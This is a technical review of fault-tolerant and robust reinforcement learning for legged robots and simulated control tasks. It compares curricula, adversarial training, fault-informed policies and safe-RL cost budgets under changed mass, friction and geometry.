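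In another case, the damage first jerks the jet into a roll of 0.44 radians per second. In a plot of roll angle and roll rate, the original state comes within reach after 0.16 seconds. Such a plot can mislead, because with an initial roll of 0.5 radians per second, the target lies inside the computed set when plotted in two dimensions but outside it in all nine. The jet may still be able to recover in that case, since the computed set is smaller than the true one. The example also places no limits on the jet's state, so it doesn't show whether the jet stays within safe limits of speed or angle during the manoeuvre.

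### Training a robot on random faults

Walking robots are harder to analyse in this way. Their feet make and break contact with the ground, so a single linear model can't describe their motion. Designers instead train neural-network controllers on simulated faults and measure how well they perform, but this doesn't guarantee that a controller will work after a fault.

In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (2021), Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto aimed to train one policy that works without fault diagnosis. In each training episode, one randomly chosen leg of a simulated four-legged Ant is faulty, and its actuator output is multiplied by k. The method, ACDR, changes k by 0.01 only when the average return beats a threshold, which then rises to the new average. They compare an "easy2hard" curriculum, which starts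 at k = 1.5 and weakens the leg, with a "hard2easy" one, which starts with a dead leg and strengthens it. They describe k as a random draw from an interval, but both ends of the published interval start at the same value and move by the same amount, so as written it never widens.

They tested each method with five random seeds and 100 trials per seed, on healthy robots and on robots with k between 0 and 0.5. The hard2easy version of ACDR had the highest reward and walked farthest in both conditions. Training with k drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.5, without a curriculum, gave worse results than training without faults, so random faults alone do not guarantee a fault-tolerant policy.

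The success of hard2easy seems to depend on what the robot practises last. Policies whose training ended with a disabled leg did poorly even on healthy robots. When Okamoto and colleagues kept k above 0.5 throughout training, most methods improved, and the robots could walk with an almost useless leg although they had never trained with one. Training at a fixed k of 1.4 also gave better average results than training at 0 or 0.2. These findings may be specific to this robot and this amount of training.

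One comparison shows why reward is a poor measure of mobility. Robots trained with a hard2easy curriculum on a fixed schedule earned more reward than robots trained the ordinary way, but they covered less ground. The reward includes 1 point for every step without a fall, so a robot can collect points by standing still.

### Letting an adversary pick the fault

Training on random faults prepares the policy for the average case. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses a greedy adversary that searches for faults that hurt the current policy. The method was also an early example of a fault-informed policy. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) group it with methods that give the controller explicit information about the damage, and they consider it rarely realistic to assume that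 this information is available.

A greedy search for the worst set of joints to damage needs little computation but can miss combinations. Suppose damage to joint A lowers a robot's score by 30 points, and damage to B or C alone lowers it by 20. Damaging A with either B or C lowers it by 50, but damaging B and C together lowers it by 90 because they support the same side. A greedy search picks A first, so it never finds the worst pair. For a robot with twelve joints, an exhaustive search of all pairs would take only 66 tests per policy if damage always meant a dead joint, but 1,056 if each joint had four levels of damage.

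Randomly sampling faults during training gives little weight to rare but severe ones, whereas training against an adversary concentrates on them and may make the policy cautious even when the robot is healthy. A fair comparison would give both policies the same amount of training and report each one's average and worst return over the same list of faults.

### Experts for particular faults

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* extends the idea of an informed policy by training a separate set of network layers, or expert, for each fault. The robot is a Unitree Go2, a small quadruped, and the four conditions are no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. A diagnosis network picks the condition from a history of sensor data, and the controller then uses only the matching expert. A shared encoder processes the observations before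 they reach the expert.

In simulations with 8,192 robots, the experts earned about as much reward as a single PPO policy when there was no fault, and they did better after every fault. Their lead was largest when both hind legs were disabled and the robot had to drag its body with its front legs, which is very different from trotting. Experts with hidden layers of 32 units performed about as well as a single policy with hidden layers of 128, whose weight matrices between hidden layers are 16 times as large.

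It is hard to tell how much of this comes from information about the fault. The experts have more parameters in total than a single policy of the same width, although only one expert runs at a time. It is also unclear whether the single policy receives the fault estimate. If it doesn't, the experiment changes both the information and the network. A single policy with the fault estimate as an extra input would separate their effects.

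Experts also divide up the training data. With about 16,384 simulated robots and four conditions, each expert learns from about 4,096 robots. If there were a separate expert for the failure of each pair of the twelve joints, each would learn from about 248. The real Go2 crossed rocky terrain with one failed hind leg and moved over flat ground on its front legs, but these demonstrations did not include a measured comparison.

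### Gait timing on a 68-kilogram robot

A light robot can often save itself with quick steps. Gravina and colleagues argue that a heavy one can't rely on this, because it has more inertia and less torque in reserve. Their robot, Kyon, weighs 68 kilograms and has twelve joints. Their policy outputs a target angle for each joint and the stepping frequency of a reference gait, so the robot can change its rhythm after a fault. The reward for following this rhythm excludes faulty legs, so the policy can either use a damaged leg or hold it up.

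During training, one random joint weakens at a random moment and stays weak for the rest of the episode. At first, the joint keeps 25% of its torque. This share falls by 1.25 percentage points after each episode in which the robot copes well enough, so it takes at least 20 successful episodes to reach zero. This curriculum makes the fault more severe over time, the opposite of the best curriculum for Ant, but Gravina and colleagues didn't compare the two.

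The controller has to infer the fault from its last three observations, which include the difference between each joint's target and measured angle. During training, a second network, the critic, receives the true fault and other hidden quantities and compresses them into 32 numbers. An extra loss trains the controller to reproduce these numbers from its own observations.

Gravina and colleagues trained four variants, five times each. An "oracle" that was given the true fault earned the most reward, followed by the full method. Versions without past observations or without the extra loss did worse. The researchers then tested the best policy from each training run on 1,024 simulated robots, with a power loss 5 seconds into a 25-second test. The ranking was similar for how well the robots followed speed commands and how long they stayed upright. Knee faults were generally the hardest. After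 losing a knee, the robot often switched to three legs, while after a hip fault the damaged leg could still help with balance.

Adding a second successive observation gave most of the benefit of a history, and longer histories added little. A complete power loss is probably easy to recognise from two observations. A motor at 80% strength would be harder to distinguish from a heavier load, so the result may not extend to gradual wear.

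The adaptive rhythm also made the robot move more smoothly. At 0.7 metres per second with a failed front knee, both the full policy and one without a reference gait switched to using three legs, but the policy without a reference gait made irregular extra contacts and had higher joint accelerations. It also trained with a different reward for lifting its feet, so the frequency output may not explain the whole difference. In simulation, the full policy climbed stairs and crossed 13-degree ramps with failed joints. The real robot was tested only on flat ground because it had no system for measuring the terrain.

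### Estimating the health of each joint

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between one general policy and a policy that receives a fault estimate. A network called HealthNet estimates each joint's remaining effectiveness, and the policy takes this estimate as an input. They compare this policy with a nominal policy trained without faults and with one trained on the same kind of faults but given no estimate. The table gives average returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the robot arm, over three random seeds.

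| Task | Nominal | Trained on faults, no estimate | With health estimate | Gain over the middle column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 633 | 642 | 776 | 21% |
| Walker, run | 237 | 267 | 370 | 39% |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 | 98% |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 | 36% |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 | 209% |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 | 86% |
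| Arm, stack cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% | 16.3 points |
| Arm, open drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% | 7.8 points |
| Arm, pick up object | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% | 4.5 points |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gains over the nominal policy, which reach 250% for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Comparing the full method with the middle column is more informative, because both policies were trained with faults. That training alone helped only modestly in most tasks and slightly reduced the success rate for stacking cubes. Adding the estimate helped much more in most tasks. However, the estimate uses ten steps of history, so if the policy in the middle column sees only the current observation, some of the gain may come simply from having a memory. The Go2 and Cassie results also concern scaled target angles rather than weak torques, as explained in the discussion of actuator faults.

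### One robust policy or an informed one?

In principle, correct information about the fault can't make the best possible policy worse, since the policy could ignore it. In practice the answer depends on the quality of the diagnosis. Suppose a robot has lost one hind leg. A gait made for the correct leg earns 8, the same gait earns 2 if the other leg is the failed one, and a cautious gait earns 6 in both cases. If the diagnosis is right with probability q, the specialised gait earns

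8q + 2(1−q) = 2 + 6q

on average, which is better than 6 only when q is above two thirds. At q = 0.95 it earns 7.7, but a wrong diagnosis still reduces the return to 2. A designer who cares about the worst case may therefore prefer the cautious gait even when the diagnosis is good.

A controller that tracks the confidence of its fault diagnosis can use a cautious gait at first and switch to a specialised one once the evidence is strong enough. A selector that always activates exactly one expert can do this only if one of its experts is the cautious gait. A policy that takes a fault estimate or an inferred summary as input can learn to hedge if its training includes wrong and uncertain estimates.

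In all three 2026 experiments, informed policies did better in simulation, on several robots, and their advantage tended to grow with the severity of the fault. The size of the benefit is less certain. Gravina and colleagues' oracle receives other information besides the fault, including noise-free observations, the body's true speed and the forces in the motors, so its lead over the full method does not measure the value of a perfect diagnosis alone. The expert policies differ from their baseline in structure, and no accuracy figures are reported for their diagnosis network. Only Zhang and colleagues compared policies with and without a health estimate after training both on the same kind of faults, and they used three seeds.

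"Robust" also has a weak meaning in these comparisons. The uninformed policies were trained on random faults for a good average return. None was trained against an action adversary, as in a PR-MDP or NR-MDP, or to maximise its return under the worst fault. The experiments therefore show that a fault estimate helps a policy trained for the average case, but not that an informed policy beats one trained for the worst case when the diagnosis is wrong.

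### Did any of them keep within a limit?

A robot that loses a leg puts more load on the others. If Kyon's legs share its weight equally, each carries about 167 newtons when it stands on four legs and 222 when it stands on three. In the same posture, the joint torques rise by a third and the heat in the motors by 78%. Whether the robot can sustain a gait therefore depends on motor heat, which the return may hardly reflect.

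None of the four learned controllers in the table below has to keep a cost within a budget.

| Study | Treatment of torque | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto and colleagues | very small penalty in the reward | reward, distance |
| *Mixture-of-Experts RL* | penalty for working joints | reward |
| Gravina and colleagues | penalty on torque and energy | reward, speed error, time upright, smoothness |
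| Zhang and colleagues | no separate cost or budget | return, success rate |

The penalties are too small to act as limits. In Gravina and colleagues' reward, following the commanded speed is worth up to 2 points per step. If one healthy joint raises its torque from 50 to 100 newton-metres, the torque penalty grows by at most 0.02. A 1% improvement in speed tracking would offset that increase, so the policy would use the extra torque even if the motor couldn't sustain the load.

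The theory of lost control authority limits every input to between −1 and 1, and the safety game adds hard limits on the state. But neither limits a total that builds up over time, such as heat. Padmanabhan and Ornik calculate such a total but don't limit it.

For learned controllers, a budget for each fault would be a practical start:

J_c(π, f) ≤ d for every fault f on a list.

Kyon has twelve joints, so a list of the healthy robot and each case in which one joint loses power has only 13 entries. A designer could estimate the motor heat for each entry in simulation and reject any policy that exceeds the permitted heat in any of them. Checking only the average wouldn't be enough. If twelve entries each produce 80% of the permitted heat and a failed knee produces 200%, the average is about 89%, but the robot still burns out a motor when that knee fails.

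## Does robustness to action changes protect against changed mass, friction or geometry?

A robot whose motors work perfectly can still differ from its simulation because its torso carries a load, the floor is wet or a replacement shin is a centimetre longer. Training against an action adversary could help in such cases in two ways. The guarantee might carry over, so that the worst-case return against the adversary is also a lower bound for the changed robot. Even without a guarantee, policies trained this way might do better on changed robots in tests.

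### Replacement can't imitate a shifted outcome

The guarantee holds for a changed robot if the adversary could have produced that robot's transitions. In a PR-MDP, the machine carries out the agent's action with probability 1−α, so every model in the uncertainty set gives the nominal next state at least that probability. Suppose a command moves a cart by 10 centimetres in one step, but moves a heavier cart by only 9. With α = 0.3, every model in the set moves the cart by 10 centimetres at least 70% of the time. The heavier cart never moves that far in one step, so its model is outside the set. If the dynamics are deterministic, the set excludes every parameter shift that changes the next state, for every α below 1.

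Random noise in the dynamics doesn't usually help. A changed model p′ can belong to the set only if

p′(s′ | s, a) ≥ (1−α) p(s′ | s, a) for every next state s′.

If the cart's displacement follows a bell curve and extra mass shifts the curve left without widening it, the ratio of the new density to the old one approaches zero on the far right, so the condition fails for every α below 1. A wheel that slips in 5% of steps, leaving the cart where it was, satisfies the condition if "stay" is an available action and α is at least 0.05.

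Replacing actions can still have a similar average effect to making the body heavier, since an adversary with α = 0.1 can reduce a full command of 1 to an average of 0.8. Over 50 steps, this average has a standard deviation of only about 0.085, and a body with a lot of inertia smooths out the jolts. Training with replaced actions may therefore prepare a robot for a steady loss of force, but the PR-MDP guarantee doesn't cover that loss.

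### A heavier point mass acts like a weaker motor

With perturbed actions, the guarantee covers a shift if some permitted action on the nominal machine has the same effect as the agent's command on the changed one. The simplest case is a motor that pushes a point mass. The acceleration is the force divided by the mass, so if the mass changes from m to m′, a command a has the effect that ka would have had on the nominal body, with

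k = m/m′.

Making a body heavier has exactly the same effect as making its motor less effective. Mixing covers effectiveness down to 1 − 2β, so β = 0.1 covers a body up to 25% heavier, while an additive bound of ε = 0.1 covers one up to 11% heavier.

| Change in mass | Equivalent effectiveness k | Smallest β | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% heavier | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 25% heavier | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
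| 50% heavier | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| twice as heavy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% lighter | 1.11 | none | 0.11, without clipping |
| half as heavy | 2.00 | none | 1.00, without clipping |

A lighter body is harder to cover than a heavier one because, at full command, it accelerates faster than the nominal body can, and a blend of two permitted actions can't exceed full force. If the body is 10% lighter and β = 0.1, the guarantee holds only for a policy whose commands stay below about 0.47 of full force.

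Extra friction acts like the bias in the earlier table of faults, except that it always opposes the motion. While the motor speeds the body up, mixing can reproduce the effect of the drag by weakening the command. When the motor brakes at full force, the friction adds to the braking, and the total again exceeds the force the motor can produce alone.

### When a change in the body is also a change in torque

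A robot arm with a motor at every joint behaves much like the point mass. Its motion follows

M(q) q̈ + h(q, q̇) = τ,

where q contains the joint angles, M describes the inertia, h collects gravity and the forces due to speed, and τ contains the motor torques. Suppose the true quantities are M′ and h′. The nominal arm would accelerate in the same way if its torques changed by

δ = M M′⁻¹ (τ − h′) + h − τ.

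Such a δ always exists, because every joint has its own motor. The only question is whether it fits within the adversary's bound.

For example, an arm might have a single, nearly weightless link 0.5 metres long, with a 4-kilogram mass at its end and a motor that delivers up to 40 newton-metres. If the real link is 10% longer than the simulated one, the arm moves as the simulated arm would if its motor delivered 83% of the commanded torque plus a bias of up to 1.8 newton-metres. Covering this difference for all commands and angles requires β = 0.11 or ε = 0.22.

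Even so, the match holds only for the joint angles. A longer link puts the hand in a different place at the same joint angles, and no torque can change that. If the reward depends on where the hand is, or if the hand can hit a table, the guarantee doesn't apply.

A cart-pole has two coordinates, the cart's position x and the pole's angle θ from the vertical, but only one motor. For a pole whose mass sits at its tip, one of the two equations of motion is

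l θ̈ = g sin θ − ẍ cos θ,

where l is the pole's length and g is gravity. The motor's force doesn't appear in it, so whatever the motor does, the two accelerations have to satisfy this equation. The masses don't appear either. A heavier cart or pole changes only the force needed for a given motion, so an adversary on the motor can imitate it. A different length changes the equation itself.

Suppose the pole leans by 0.1 radians, the cart isn't accelerating, and the pole is 0.5 metres long instead of 1 metre. The pole then falls with an angular acceleration of 1.96 radians per second squared, twice the nominal value. To make the nominal pole fall that fast, the motor would have to accelerate the cart backwards at about 1 metre per second squared, but the real cart isn't accelerating. No action gives the nominal system both the same pole acceleration and the same cart acceleration, so the shorter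 pole lies outside the set for every β and ε. Friction in the pole's hinge lies outside the set for the same reason, since it also enters the equation without the motor's force.

Walking robots have this problem in more directions. The simulated biped Walker2d has six motors but nine coordinates, because no motor acts directly on the torso's height, horizontal position or tilt. Suppose a one-legged robot is in mid-air and its hip sits at the centre of mass of both torso and leg. If the torso has ten times the leg's inertia, swinging the leg by 10 degrees turns the torso back by 1 degree. With twice the torso inertia, it turns back by half a degree. The hip motor can swing the leg faster or slower, but it can't change this ratio.

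Lower friction can make a foot slide when it would otherwise have gripped, which reduces its push on the body. A weaker command at the nominal friction could produce the same reduced push, but the foot would not slide.

The one important exception is a walking robot whose parts all become heavier by the same factor c, with their rotational inertia growing in proportion. Gravity, inertia, the contact forces and the friction limit then all grow by c. If its joints have no springs or damping, the robot moves exactly as the nominal one would with all torques divided by c. Robustness with β = 0.1 therefore covers a robot that is 25% heavier all over, but generally not the same robot with a heavy backpack.

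A shift outside the set doesn't have to do much harm. Suppose a policy's value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and the shift moves the next state by at most x in any one step. The policy then loses at most

γ L x / (1−γ).

This bound also applies to ordinary policies. Training against an adversary could still help by keeping the robot away from places where the value drops steeply, such as the ledge in the earlier example. A heavy robot that stops a little late would also fall there.

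### Tests with changed masses

Tessler and colleagues associate the NR-MDP with heavier or lighter robots, and the coverage argument supports this for heavier ones. But in their Hopper tests with unseen masses, PR-MDP training was more reliable than NR-MDP training and worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it appears because Tessler and colleagues chose their settings using the same tests that produced it. The best of many noisy averages usually overstates how well the chosen settings would do in a fresh test.

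The other robots provide a fresh test because they used the settings from Hopper, but most of the discussion of them concerns a different disturbance. In the main comparison, although it is captioned "Robustness to model uncertainty", the experimenters replaced some actions with random ones and did not change the robots' bodies. The curves for changed masses are in an appendix, without numerical results. PR-MDP training failed on InvertedPendulum, but this is little evidence about transfer because the agent may never have learned to balance.

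In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained controllers against an adversary that pushed on the robot's body, then tested them with changed mass, friction or both. They report that these controllers coped significantly better than ones trained without an adversary. They left out a simulated swimmer because neither change affected it much.

Their adversary could imitate only some of the test shifts. An extra mass at one point of the body acts like a force at that point, so a strong enough adversary pushing on a pole's centre can imitate extra mass there. On Hopper and Walker2d, however, the adversary pushed on the feet, while the tests changed the mass of the torso. A better return in those tests therefore shows that robustness transferred to changes the adversary could not have produced.

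Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, included Pinto and colleagues' method (RARL) in a newer comparison. Their own method, RAPO, trains with a set of simulators that have different physical parameters, and it gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly:

w_k ∝ ρ_k exp(−c h_k).

Here ρ_k is the initial weight of simulator k, h_k is the policy's estimated value in that simulator, and c sets how strongly training concentrates on simulators where this value is low. With three equally weighted simulators, values of 10, 8 and 4, and c = 0.5, the weights become 4%, 11% and 84%. A limit on the total change from the initial weights determines c.

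RAPO's second adversary can make the next state worse than the simulator predicts, up to a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. On its own, this adversary would have the same limitation as a PR-MDP. If the nominal model is deterministic, every next state except the predicted one has probability zero, so any other outcome makes the divergence infinite. RAPO addresses this limitation by also using simulators with different masses and frictions.

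Kim and Sreenath trained policies on Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper with physical parameters scaled between 0.8 and 1.2, then tested them with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled separately from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. On Walker2d, with five seeds per setting, RAPO kept high returns at the extremes, while ordinary PPO's returns collapsed outside the training range. RARL was unstable on Walker2d and degraded quickly on Hopper, so the early success of training with adversarial forces doesn't seem to carry over to every implementation. Raising friction above its normal value made no difference, presumably because the feet already had enough grip.

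In a harder task, a drone carries a load on a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The test used a 0.5-kilogram load and a 1-metre cable, with random forces up to twice as strong as in training. No motor acts directly on the load, so the longer cable is the same kind of shift as the changed pole.

| Method | Crashes, changed system | Tracking error, changed system (cm) | Tracking error, training range (cm) |
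|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst cases) | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with randomised physics | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Training against forces helped here, but randomising the physics helped more, and RAPO did best. The tracking errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. The crash rates are only rough. Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can only produce multiples of 5%, not 12% or 16%. Even zero crashes in 20 flights would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

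### Robust, or just better trained?

Tessler and colleagues suspect that their higher undisturbed returns come from a regularising effect, in which training steers learning towards policies that generalise better. This complicates the mass tests, because a higher return on a heavier robot may reflect better overall performance rather than robustness to mass. Suppose one policy earns 1,000 on the nominal robot and 700 on a heavy one, and another earns 1,200 and 840. Both keep 70% of their return, even though the second earns more on the heavy robot.

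*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) gives a policy a small bonus for actions that a second network can predict from the previous action and the states before and after. The method, TERL, uses no adversary and no altered bodies. At half the normal mass, its average score over six locomotion tasks was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is the best method's undisturbed score. RPC, an earlier method that limits how much information about the state a policy uses, scored 0.45. But TERL kept 75.5% of its own undisturbed score and RPC kept 73.7%, so almost all of TERL's lead came from better performance on the normal robot.

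The reason for the performance advantage matters to the claim that an action adversary protects against changed masses, because a longer training run or a better exploration method might give the same benefit. It may not matter to a designer who only wants the heavy robot to walk.

Exploration is a plausible cause of the benefit from PR-MDP training, which disappeared when the adversary's actions were missing from the training data. It is a less likely cause for NR-MDP training, which kept its advantage without them. Tessler and colleagues don't report a comparison with a policy trained on random action replacements at the same rate α. That policy would be trained on similarly varied data but not optimized for the worst case, so the comparison would separate the two explanations.

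Ordinary training can also produce considerable tolerance to added mass. Xie, Da and colleagues trained a Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and pace without an adversary or varied physics in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020). In simulation, the trotting policies carried about 9 extra kilograms and the pacing policies about 20. The real robot trotted with 10 extra kilograms and paced with 8. The standard was low, since a policy passed if it stayed upright for more than 10 seconds, even if it didn't keep to the commanded speed.

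Xie and colleagues attribute much of this to design choices such as soft feedback gains and an estimate of the body's velocity. They found that randomising parameters unnecessarily could make policies conservative and add little robustness. A test of action-robust training under changed mass therefore needs a well-designed controller trained without an adversary as its baseline. Otherwise, researchers may credit the adversary with tolerance that good design would have provided anyway.

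### Do the same methods cope best with noisy actions and changed masses?

If robustness to changed actions and robustness to changed masses were largely the same property, methods would rank similarly on both. You, Wang and Liu's TERL experiments test this directly, because they put the same policies through both kinds of change, with 20 seeds per task. They also included RPC, LZ-SAC, which rewards action sequences that compress well, and soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that TERL builds on. The table shows the percentage of its undisturbed score that each method kept. The noise is Gaussian, with its standard deviation in the units of the commands.

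| Change | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass × 0.5 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| Mass × 0.75 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| Mass × 1.25 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Mass × 1.5 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Action noise 0.1 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| Action noise 0.2 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 79.9 | 93.8 |
| Action noise 0.3 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 |

TERL and RPC take the first two places in every row, so the noise and mass results partly agree. But at the strongest noise, LZ-SAC keeps 21 points less than SAC, while with 50% more mass it keeps 5 points more. Averaged over the four masses, the two are practically equal, so a designer who chose between them by their action-noise results would have expected too large a difference.

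The percentages have no error margins, and four methods are too few for a firm conclusion. It is also unclear exactly what changed in the mass tests. You and colleagues describe them as scaling "the gravity of the robot body", which could mean changing its weight but not its inertia, whereas changing its mass would change both.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for a related method, MTC, which rewards policies whose states and actions are both predictable from the past. On eight tasks, MTC scored highest even under strong action noise, but under changed masses the paper claims a lead only for small changes. On a task in which a two-legged robot has to stand, removing the part of MTC that predicts actions made the policy worse under large changes in mass but hardly affected its tolerance of action noise.

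One reason for the mismatch is that random noise averages out. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average disturbance over 25 steps is typically about 0.06. If a robot becomes 50% heavier all over, every full command loses a third of its effect, so the change always weakens the command. TERL kept 90% of its score under that noise and 80% with the extra mass, although the two disturbances are similar in size at any single step.

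How well a robot copes with a permanently weak motor should therefore predict how well it copes with changed mass better than its performance under noise does. Results from Xie and colleagues fit this, though they cover only two gaits. The team lowered the proportional gain of the joint controllers from its normal value of 40, which reduces the torque for a given position error, and recorded the lowest gain at which the robot stayed upright.

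| Gait | Added mass (kg) | Lowest gain (Nm/rad) | Strongest sideways push (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot, simulation | 9 | 27 | 50 |
| Pace, simulation | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| Trot, real robot | 10 | 27 | not measured |
| Pace, real robot | 8 | 30 | not measured |

In simulation, the pacing policies tolerated more mass and weaker gains than the trotting policies. The trotting policies handled sideways pushes better, although that difference is within the spread between policies. On the real robot, the trotting policy did better with both more mass and weaker gains.

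Kim and Sreenath also found the same ranking when they scaled motor torque, a permanent change in effectiveness, as when they changed mass. RAPO did better than PPO with randomised physics, which did better than plain PPO. But the two better methods had both trained with varied physics, so their success doesn't show that robustness to action changes carries over to changes in the body. Neither Kim and Sreenath nor the two papers on predictable behaviour tested a policy trained in a PR-MDP or an NR-MDP, so the 2019 curves remain the most direct evidence on changed masses.

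## Do cost limits hold in changed environments after training with an action adversary?

A controller that stays within its cost budget during training may exceed it once the robot's body changes. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots with ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which maximises reward within a budget. The policies met the budget 97% of the time during training, but in only 51% of tests on altered robots.

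The team repeated the training with a PR-MDP adversary that tries to raise the cost, then removed the adversary for the tests. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) reports the same comparison for a weaker version of the adversary. The two studies share a first author, tasks and test settings, and their numbers for ordinary training and for the weaker adversary are identical, so they count as one body of evidence.

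### Five tasks with altered bodies

The tests changed one physical parameter for each type of robot.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Parameter changed | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | cart outside a permitted range | pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Walker Walk, Walker Run | a joint moving too fast | torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Quadruped Walk, Quadruped Run | a joint bent too far | torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

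An episode has 1,000 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost of either 0 or 1. The budget is 100, so a robot may break its limit in a tenth of the steps on average. Both papers define the budget for discounted costs, but with their discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total could never exceed 100. In practice the budget must apply to the undiscounted total.

All methods used CRPO, which raises the reward while the estimated cost is within the budget and lowers the cost otherwise. Training took 1 million steps for each of five random seeds, and each trained policy ran for 10 episodes in every altered environment.

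Queeney and Benosman tried four levels for each limit and chose the strictest at which CRPO still earned as much reward as training without a limit. For the two running tasks, they chose the level with the smallest loss of reward. The limits therefore conflict little with the tasks. On a machine where they conflict more, staying within the limits after the environment changes may reduce reward more than it did here.

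The adversary replaced the agent's action with probability 0.05 or 0.1, the latter being the default from the 2019 work on PR-MDPs. It was updated once for every ten agent updates. It was trained only to maximise the cost, without the second adversary that lowers the reward in the full constrained problem described earlier.

### Fewer violations, at a price in reward

With an override probability of 0.1, the policies met the budget in 88% of the tests, and their average cost and reward were 0.28 and 0.95 times those of ordinary safe training. Halving the probability to 0.05 raised the reward to 1.05 times that of ordinary safe training, but it also raised the cost to 0.48 times, and the policies met the budget in 82% of the tests.

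The relative rewards are averages of ratios, one for each task and test environment, so a score above 1 can hide a loss on the unaltered robot. Suppose an ordinarily trained policy earns 900 on the unaltered robot and 300 on a badly altered one, while a robust policy earns 800 and 450. The ratios are 0.89 and 1.5, which average 1.19, although the robust policy's total reward is only 4% higher.

The stronger adversary may have made the policies so cautious by using up most of the cost budget. At a probability of 0.1, it controls about 100 of the 1,000 steps. If each of those steps had a cost of 1, the adversary alone would use the whole budget, and CRPO would keep lowering the cost until the agent's own actions added almost nothing. At 0.05, the adversary would use only half the budget. This estimate is rough, since one override may do no harm while another leaves a joint moving too fast for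 several steps. But it is consistent with the results, because a policy trained to add little cost of its own would stay well under the limit once the adversary is removed.

The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. On the two Quadruped tasks, the policies trained with the adversary had almost no cost in the tests. On the other three tasks, they met the budget less reliably, most clearly in Cartpole Swingup. The loss of reward was most visible in Walker Run and Quadruped Run.

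None of these results follows from the PR-MDP guarantee, which doesn't cover such parameter shifts under these deterministic dynamics. The Quadruped results may be good because replacing actions has a similar effect, on average, to making the body heavier. A longer pole or torso changes the geometry instead.

The tests can't confirm this explanation, because each type of robot was tested with a different parameter and a different kind of cost. The Quadruped's limit is on its joint angles, and a robot can stay within such a limit by taking smaller steps, whatever its weight. Half of the density range also makes the torso lighter, which is unlike weakening a motor. Varying the Walker's torso density and the Quadruped's torso length as well would have separated the effect of the parameter from that of the task.

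### The cost of training with an adversary

The adversary's overrides break the cost limit during training, when the robot carries them out. Queeney and colleagues measured the cost at the end of training on the unaltered robot, with the overrides included. On the Quadruped tasks, training with the adversary had the highest cost of all the methods, although the same policies had almost no cost without the adversary.

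These violations do no damage in a simulator. On a real machine running at 50 steps per second, 1 million steps take about five and a half hours. With an override probability of 0.1, the machine would carry out about 100,000 commands chosen to break its limit, or about five per second. If the limit protects a gearbox from excessive joint speed, the gearbox may fail before training ends.

PR-MDP training on Hopper lost its advantage when the adversary's actions weren't executed, so keeping those actions out of the real machine isn't an easy remedy. Lowering the override probability helps, but a probability of 0.05 would still produce about 50,000 harmful commands.

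A designer with a simulator can avoid the damage, but can often also vary the simulated body. The action adversary is most attractive when a simulator exists but nobody knows which of its parameters will be wrong.

### Robustness without touching the robot

Queeney and colleagues designed their own method, Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP), to avoid harmful actions during training. The robot acts normally and the algorithm stores what happened. When it later updates its value estimates, it replaces the observed next state s′ with a worse, virtual one:

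s̃′ = s + (1 + δ)(s′ − s),

with a separate δ for every coordinate of the state. If a joint moved from 0.50 to 0.60 radians and δ is 0.02, the virtual joint moved to 0.602. One small network picks the δ that lowers the estimated future reward the most, and another picks the δ that raises the estimated future cost the most. The average size of δ is held near 2%, and the networks can't exceed 4%.

The method is named after its uncertainty set. Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions by the effort of moving probability from one to the other. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this effort stays finite when the distributions have no outcomes in common, so the set can include a model in which the robot always moves slightly farther than in the nominal one. Queeney and colleagues prove that finding the worst model in the set is equivalent to finding the worst virtual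 next states, a search their networks only approximate.

The virtual states also don't have to be reachable by any action, which is an advantage over an action adversary when the geometry changes. But they may be impossible for any robot, for example if a joint's angle changes more than observed while its speed stays the same.

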